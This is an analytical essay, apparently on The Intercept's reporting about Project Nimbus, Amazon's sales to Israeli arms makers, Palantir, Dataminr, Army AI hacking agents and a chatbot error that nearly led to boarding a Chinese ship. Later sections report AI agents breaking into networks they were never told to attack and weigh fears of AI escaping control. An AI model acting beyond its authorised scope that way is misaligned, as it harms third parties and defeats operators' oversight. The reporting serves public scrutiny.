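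The article also quoted an email from December 2020, when Google was preparing its bid. Edward du Boulay, a company lawyer, warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He wrote that Israel could change the contract on its own, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use. He was predicting the terms before there was a deal, but his description fits the tender language.

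Google spokesperson Atle Erlingsson replied that the company had been very clear about the contract and the terms that govern it, and that "Nothing has changed". He would not discuss the adjusted terms. Israel's finance ministry called them confidential, and neither side has published them since. They may keep much of Google's standard wording, but without the text it is impossible to tell which protections Israel removed.

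Google's own files also give its position some support. The New York Times reported on them that same month, in a story that Deccan Herald ran as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Google had asked Israel to write the AI principles into the contract. Israel did not, but it said Google could suspend customers who broke Google's terms of service or acceptable use policy. The files weaken Google's position on the military question, however. Google expected $525 million from the Ministry of Defense between 2021 and 2028, about 42 percent of the $1.26 billion it forecast for the deal, and $208 million from the rest of the central government.

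### Google's private assessment

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, published in May 2025, drew on two internal reports. Google wrote the first in January 2021, three months before it won the contract, and the second afterwards. The Times had already published the most quotable warning, that Israel could use Google's cloud in violating human rights in the West Bank. It had also reported that Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine-learning tools from Israel's military. According to the Times, Google had taken that approach in other countries but not in Israel.

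The Intercept also reported that Google forecast $3.3 billion in revenue between 2023 and 2027 from a cloud data centre in Israel. This is far more than the Times's figure, presumably because it includes private customers, such as banks and the drug company Teva.

The Intercept also reported Google's admission that it would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software. The Intercept presented this as new, although the Times had already reported BSR's worry that Google would have little understanding of how its Israeli customers used the cloud. A Google employee had also told The Intercept in 2022 that the company had no technical means of monitoring any of its cloud customers.

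The two reports describe unusual contract terms. Google could not restrict what data the military or the security service, Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for anything that did not break the laws they were subject to. If another country's authorities asked for data, Google had to tell Israel as early as possible and resist the request. This might mean breaching international legal orders, according to the second report. Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

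Google also agreed to set up a Classified Team of Israeli employees with security clearances. They would receive information from the Israeli state that they could not share with the rest of Google, train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills. According to the first report, Google's cloud business offered no other country such an arrangement. Nimbus was for unclassified work, including work for the defence ministry and Shin Bet. Classified work belonged to a second contract, code-named Natrolite, and Google did not respond when asked whether it was involved in that contract. If Google is not involved, its public statement that Nimbus does not involve "classified" work is accurate, but reveals little about how much work Google does for the military.

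Google did not answer The Intercept's detailed questions and repeated the December statement word for word. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who read parts of the first report, argued in the article that Google could not reconcile the report with the United Nations principles on business and human rights, which Google says it follows and which require companies to check for harm. *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, from the Asser Institute, the research centre in The Hague where he works, makes the same case. However, the principles are voluntary, and there is almost no precedent for holding a software company liable for what an army does with its products. A court would want to know how directly Google's services contributed to a crime and what Google knew, which the reports help to establish.

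### Amazon's sales files

Amazon has said much less about Nimbus than Google has, and until October 2025 The Intercept had also published much less about Amazon's role. The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers* drew on internal financial data and emails between Amazon staff and Israeli customers. The tender document had shown that Rafael and IAI would have to buy any cloud services from Google or Amazon. The internal files showed that both bought from Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Rafael got a discount of unknown size, and the defence ministry got a 35 percent discount.

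In 2024 Rafael wanted to start testing generative AI through Bedrock, an Amazon service that rents out models by several developers. It asked for Amazon's own Titan model and Anthropic's Claude, and the files indicate that it was able to buy access to both. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to design or produce weapons, and The Intercept wrote that it was unclear how a company that exists to make weapons could comply. Rafael could comply if its staff used Claude to summarise invoices, because the clauses quoted in the article forbid certain uses and do not exclude arms makers as customers. Using Claude to design a missile would clearly breach the policy. The files do not establish how Rafael used the model.

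Anthropic did not answer questions about Rafael or about whether it would allow an arms maker to use Claude, saying only that all customers must follow its usage policy. Amazon declined to comment, including on whether it had assessed the human rights risks of these sales, as its published principles suggest it would. The arms makers did not respond.

The defence ministry also bought Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. One purchase was for an "OSINT" (open-source intelligence, such as from social media) project of the army's Central Command, which covers the West Bank. Other customers were a nuclear research centre at Soreq and unnamed government offices in the West Bank. Another Amazon document described lobbying to let the company store classified military data, which the army and spy agencies had been reluctant to move.

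Much of the article describes the wounds Rafael's missiles cause and the attacks in which Israel used them. The attacks are relevant to whether Amazon should have these customers, but the files record only purchases and do not link any particular weapon or strike to Amazon's cloud.

### The finalised contract and evidence of use

The same month, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call got closer to the signed terms than The Intercept had. The Guardian obtained leaked finance ministry papers, including a finalised version of the contract. According to the +972 article, which The Wire republished, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy fines. The companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to the contract,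 according to a government memo.

This supports The Intercept's reading of the tender language and conflicts with the assurance in the Times's documents that Google could suspend customers. The contract should carry more weight than a statement made during negotiations, provided that The Guardian saw the signed version. In September 2025 Microsoft, which has separate contracts with Israel, cut off some of the Israeli military's access after the same reporters revealed that the military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Google and Amazon could not lawfully do the same under the Nimbus terms.

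The papers also describe a secret signal for cases where a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. Within 24 hours, the company would have to pay Israel a sum based on that country's telephone code, so an order from the United States (+1) would mean 1,000 shekels and one from Italy (+39) would mean 3,900. If even that payment would break the court's order, the company would pay 100,000 shekels instead. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders, and Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. Neither company said whether it had ever sent such a payment.

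Evidence of how the military used these services has come mainly from other outlets. In a speech in July 2024, the head of the army's computing unit confirmed that it was using commercial cloud and AI services in the war. +972 obtained a recording of the speech, which Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* describes. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that, within weeks of the Hamas attack of October 2023, a Google employee had pressed for the defence ministry to get more access to the company's AI. The employee warned that the ministry would otherwise go to Amazon, according to Washington Examiner's *Google sold AI technology to IDF following Gaza war outbreak*. The Intercept (2024) also covered the army's reported use of Google Photos to identify people in Gaza, which is a separate matter.

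The most specific evidence concerns Amazon and dates from November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. The Guardian reported that in the first months of the war, the army uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to run Rekognition on them. The army reportedly used the service, whose purchase The Intercept's files had recorded, to look for hostages and suspected militants. The army would not comment. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, but The Guardian reported that the army had notified the company of the upload, which would mean Amazon knew at least something about the project.

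### Protest at Google

Staff protests ended Google's main role in Maven but have not stopped Nimbus. In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google first fired 28 employees, saying that protesters had taken over office space, World Israel News reported. It eventually fired about 50. That October it banned unauthorised signs and messages on whiteboards. Emaan Haseem, a fired engineer, told The Intercept that she had chosen Google partly to avoid working for an arms company such as Raytheon.

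In 2025, some shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed an independent audit of how Google checks whether customers use its products to harm human rights in conflict zones. They named Nimbus as a risk. The board recommended voting against the proposal. Its reasons included Google's AI principles, from which the company had deleted the bans on weapons and surveillance that February.

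Opposition continued in 2026, but with fewer people and less effect than in 2018. When news leaked that Google would let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, according to Fortune (2026), but management went ahead. *Google und Israel* (2026), an article on the German news site Israelnetz, describes American graduates walking out of a speech by Pichai over Google's work for Israel. In October a group of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI research division, resigned over military sales. They argue that oversight of how the systems are used is inadequate and that employees keep quiet for fear of harming their careers, according to Wolman's Hebrew article on the Israeli news site Ynet, *Google Deepens Its Ties With the Military, and Its AI Researchers Leave in Protest* (2026).

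Google left Maven by letting an 18-month contract expire. The first term of Nimbus lasts until 2028, and according to Google's own report, the company would have little chance of leaving if Israel then chose to extend the contract.

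## AI surveillance, autonomous weapons and the podcasts

An army can use a technology company's product for surveillance without a contract like Nimbus. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers were using Google Photos, a free photo storage service, to identify Palestinians in Gaza. The officers uploaded pictures of people they already knew about and used the search function to recognise them in new images. Software of this kind turns each face into a list of numbers and matches two faces when their numbers are close enough.

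The Intercept followed up in April by asking Google whether the Israeli army's use of Google Photos broke its rules, which forbid using the service to promote activities that cause serious and immediate harm. Google replied that Photos groups similar faces and does not identify unknown people. That is true, but the army was supplying the names itself. Google would not say whether it considered the use a breach. The Intercept's story added no new evidence of what the army had done, and the evidence still comes from the Times's interviews with Israeli officers. Some of them said the wider face recognition programme, built mainly on software from the Israeli company Corsight, had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas members.

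Social media posts are easier to collect, because users publish them. Dataminr, a New York company, pays X (formerly Twitter) for the full stream of public posts as they appear. Its software scans them all for signs of fires, shootings or demonstrations and sends alerts to newsrooms, police forces and federal agencies.

In 2020 The Intercept reported that police had received Dataminr alerts about the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Twitter banned the use of its data for surveillance but saw a public benefit in alerts for emergency services, and Dataminr denied that its alerts were surveillance. In March 2024 Biddle reported on emails in which Dataminr told the Secret Service that it still had the full stream of public posts after Elon Musk bought Twitter. X had meanwhile gone to court for the right to publish more about the national security demands it receives for users' data.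 The lawsuit was about secret demands and Dataminr was buying public posts, so X's two positions don't strictly conflict, but a protester whose post reaches the police may not care about the difference. In 2025 The Intercept reported that Los Angeles police had used Dataminr to follow protests about Gaza.

The automated towers on the Mexican border use a third kind of software, which picks out people and vehicles in video so that no agent has to watch every screen. In April 2025 The Intercept described a government contract document about upgrading camera towers in Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection planned to run IBM detection software on the video and combine the feeds in Google's cloud. In 2020, after an earlier Intercept story about the agency and Google, Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, told employees that the agency was not testing the company's products for a "virtual wall".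 The 2025 document doesn't prove that this was false when Kurian wrote it. It also describes only a plan, so it doesn't show how well the software works or whether every tower got it.

### Palantir, from the NSA to New York's hospitals

Palantir sells software that lets analysts search a customer's existing databases together and see, for instance, which people share a phone number or an address. Biddle's February 2017 story used the Snowden archive to show how the software helped the NSA and its allies. The NSA's XKEYSCORE system searches intercepted internet traffic, including emails, chats and browsing histories, and returns more than an analyst can easily read. Palantir had built an add-on that moved XKEYSCORE results into its own software, where analysts could map the connections. Staff from the British agency GCHQ who saw a demonstration in 2008 wrote that they were very impressed.

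Palantir usually responds to criticism by saying that it supplies software and does not collect the data. The Snowden files are consistent with that, since the NSA and GCHQ did the intercepting. But they also show that Palantir adapted its software to the agencies' needs rather than just selling them a finished product.

Nine years later, in February, The Intercept (2026) reported from contract materials that New York City's public hospital system had paid Palantir nearly $4 million since 2023 to help it recover money for treatment. Palantir's software automatically scanned patients' health notes to "increase charges captured from missed opportunities". Presumably it looked for care that doctors had recorded but the hospitals had not billed to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, or to another payer. The hospitals said the software made their billing more efficient.

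Activists and local organisers protested. Palantir also works for the military and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, and a public hospital treats many patients who have reason to fear ICE. The billing contract meant that an ICE contractor's software was processing notes that patients expect their doctors to keep confidential, but it is not evidence that ICE saw anyone's records.

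In March The Intercept (2026) reported that the deal was "coming to an end", citing testimony to the city council. The order of events suggests that the publicity helped. But a hospital system can let a contract run out for other reasons, such as cost or a replacement system, so the end of the deal doesn't by itself show that the protesters forced a cancellation.

### AI agents for the Army's hackers

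Unlike the four surveillance products and Palantir's billing tool, which leave the next step to a person, an AI agent can carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported in October on ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for agents that would find and "neutralize" targets in an adversary's computer systems. The command defends the Army's networks and hacks military targets, work that soldiers have so far mostly done at keyboards. A question-and-answer paper for possible contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

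According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog post summarising the story, the Army could first set "predefined triggers" for what the agents attack and where. After that, the software "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is unclear from the quoted documents who would be responsible if an agent hit the wrong system. The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage.

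Much of this was already public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found the phrase about minimal oversight on the website of the innovation centre that helps run the programme, along with slides from a June event for contractors. The leaked question-and-answer paper added the emphasis on attack. Stanciuc also found that the Army had gone beyond a call for ideas. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs in early October, and on 8 October the Army picked one from a company it has not named.

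No contract was in place by early October, so the papers show what the Army wants but not what any software can do. The June slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work, and that date has probably slipped. In August 2025, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) drew on a similar document to report that US Special Operations Command was interested in machine-learning tools for overseas propaganda that would "suppress dissenting arguments". Wish lists like these are good evidence of what officers would do if they could, but many of the items on them are never built.

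The experts quoted on ECHOTRIBBLE have more varied backgrounds than the critics in the OpenAI stories. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called the idea "incredibly dangerous" because existing agents have attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. Krueger also founded Evitable, a group that wants a moratorium on AI development. Hyrum Anderson, who runs a security company and has worked on cybersecurity for the US government, said, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of an agent that takes down an American water utility because the enemy has been operating from inside it. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the research organisation RAND, said current models lack the knowledge of the world that soldiers use to recognise when an order has become a bad idea.

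Better targeting would do less to answer Anderson's objection than the others. The Army may choose the right target and still lose track of what an agent does on the way to it, and the more freedom the agent has, the less its operators will know in time to intervene. Nobody in the story makes the case for the programme, which is presumably speed. Hostile hackers have AI agents too, and a soldier who must approve every step will be slower than an opponent who lets an agent act without approval.

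Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, has described a more careful approach to a different project, which uses AI agents to search the Pentagon's own network for intruders. He said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that humans were still responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agent take risks on its own. ECHOTRIBBLE would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The Pentagon's best-known rule of this kind, its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it exempts cyber tools and so does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE.

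The programme is part of a wider push. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Former defence officials told The Intercept that the plans risked waste and fraud. Bot Mutiny also reported that the Pentagon's AI office had told government auditors it had filled only three of the ten posts on its responsible AI team.

### The Chinese ship

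Three weeks before the ECHOTRIBBLE story, Biddle (2026) published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a column about a military accident that AI had nearly caused. Biddle complained in the rest of the headline that "No One Seems to Care". The facts come from a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, in which Lillis and Cohen (2026) relied on four anonymous sources to describe an episode from the spring, during the US war with Iran.

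An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) noted in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made it look like any other report. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not look more closely at the report until then. When they did, they found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon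 did not comment.

One of the four sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN made a much weaker claim, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". A precedent supports the weaker claim. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in a Saudi port found none. China demanded an apology and did not get one, but there was no fighting. However, China had agreed to that inspection, while in 2026 armed Americans would have been boarding in the middle of a war. The military came close to a dangerous confrontation with China, but nobody knows whether it came close to war, because that depends on what the ship's crew and the Chinese government would have done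 next.

The second half of the headline is wrong. Six days before the column appeared, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had demanded investigations of the ship incident and of a US strike in Minab, Iran. In that strike, an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on old map data. The senators wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access. Months earlier, in May, AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) described "notes of caution" about the technology from top military leaders. The incident may well have received less attention than it deserved, and less than the simultaneous argument about human extinction, but that is a much smaller complaint.

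### Is fear of rogue AI a distraction?

Biddle's column is mainly about that argument. In the weeks before it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during tests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, agreed and put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Biddle objected that nobody could explain in any detail how a language model would end humanity. The ship incident, by contrast, involved real weapons and two nuclear powers, and a human was supervising the software throughout. Natasha Lennard's column two weeks earlier had also treated such fears as a distraction.

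The column is right that the mistake about the ship did not need a rogue machine to get as far as it did. An analyst trusted a chatbot, other people trusted the analyst's report, and each step looked normal to whoever took it. A rule that somebody must check the original evidence before troops board a ship would have helped much more than rules about runaway AI. Biddle can also fairly complain that a figure like Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate that sounds more exact than it is.

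People who fear losing control of AI usually worry that a capable system will pursue the goal it was given by means its makers did not expect and cannot stop. This could happen whether or not the system has desires, so they need not believe, as Biddle suggests they do, that computers might develop malice. Biddle compares the break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course, which is close to their point. In the ECHOTRIBBLE story, Marcellino similarly warned that powerful machines without judgment may pursue a goal in a way their operators did not intend, and Krueger's group exists to prevent that kind of outcome on a larger scale. The Intercept takes this argument seriously when it reports on the Army's agents, but its columnists dismiss it when it comes from Anthropic employees.

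There is real evidence for that argument too. Bot Mutiny recounts from The Intercept's own list that AI agents got into the computers of the Australian government and the AI company Hugging Face when nobody had told them to attack anything. These incidents are a long way from extinction, but so was the near-boarding of one ship. Biddle's path from there to human extinction requires the boarding to lead to a clash, the clash to a war, the war to a nuclear exchange, and the exchange to the death of everyone. Many researchers doubt that even a large nuclear war would kill everyone. That chain is at least as speculative as the ones mocked in the column.

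Vagueness is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A common reply is that a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster even if they can't predict the winning moves. The analogy works only if future AI systems are much more capable than people and have goals that conflict with theirs, and the two sides disagree about that. But it does show that asking for a detailed scenario won't settle the disagreement.

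The idea that one fear crowds out the other is harder to support. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, goes straight from the ship to Coxon's resignation and the warnings of extinction. Biddle cites bills that would require an emergency "kill switch" or halt AI development as signs of panic, but they would also restrict the companies he wants held to account. And giving AI agents access to military systems matters to both camps, because it makes ordinary mistakes more harmful and people less able to intervene.

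### Intercepted and The Intercept Briefing

The Intercept's writers make the same case more bluntly in its podcasts. Intercepted, a weekly programme of interviews and commentary, ran from January 2017 to July 2024, with Jeremy Scahill as its first host. It mostly covered war, politics and national security, and often dealt with surveillance by interviewing people who had reported on it. In January 2018 Scahill interviewed James Risen, who had joined The Intercept from the New York Times. Risen said that pressure from the Bush administration had led the Times to delay his story on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping of Americans by more than a year, and he described how editors and officials had argued over whether the public should know.

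The Intercept Briefing replaced it. In September 2026 it recorded an episode before an audience in Los Angeles with Biddle and Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the independent technology site 404 Media. The Intercept published the discussion as *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026). Host Akela Lacy led the conversation from number-plate cameras to the war in Iran.

Biddle said that abilities people used to associate with the NSA or the CIA are now for sale: "You can just be a contractor in Virginia." Koebler added that buying from contractors lets the government "sidestep warrant requirements", because the companies do things an agency would need a judge's permission to do. The law is less settled than Koebler suggests. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company, but US agencies maintain that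 the ruling does not cover data anyone can buy. Still, Koebler's point connects stories The Intercept published separately, about Dataminr, Palantir and the data purchases that worried critics of OpenAI's contract.

Biddle also put his view of AI risk in its most persuasive form in the conversation, two weeks before the column. He argued that anyone who credits AI with motives of its own is "letting Sam Altman off the hook". Koebler argued that rich people are driving the technology and that governments can regulate them. Many people who fear losing control of AI would agree, since they also want governments to restrain the companies.

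The live episode is somewhat less careful than the written work. Its introduction states that Hegseth's department "uses Claude to bomb Iran", but the underlying newspaper report said that a military command had used Anthropic's models to help identify targets. Biddle told the audience that "the entire political spectrum hates" Flock's cameras. Opposition does come from both left and right, but police departments keep buying the cameras with budgets that have political support. Listeners who want to check a claim about a contract will need to consult the articles. The episode does offer practical advice, which the investigations mostly lack, on how ordinary people can give less data to such companies.
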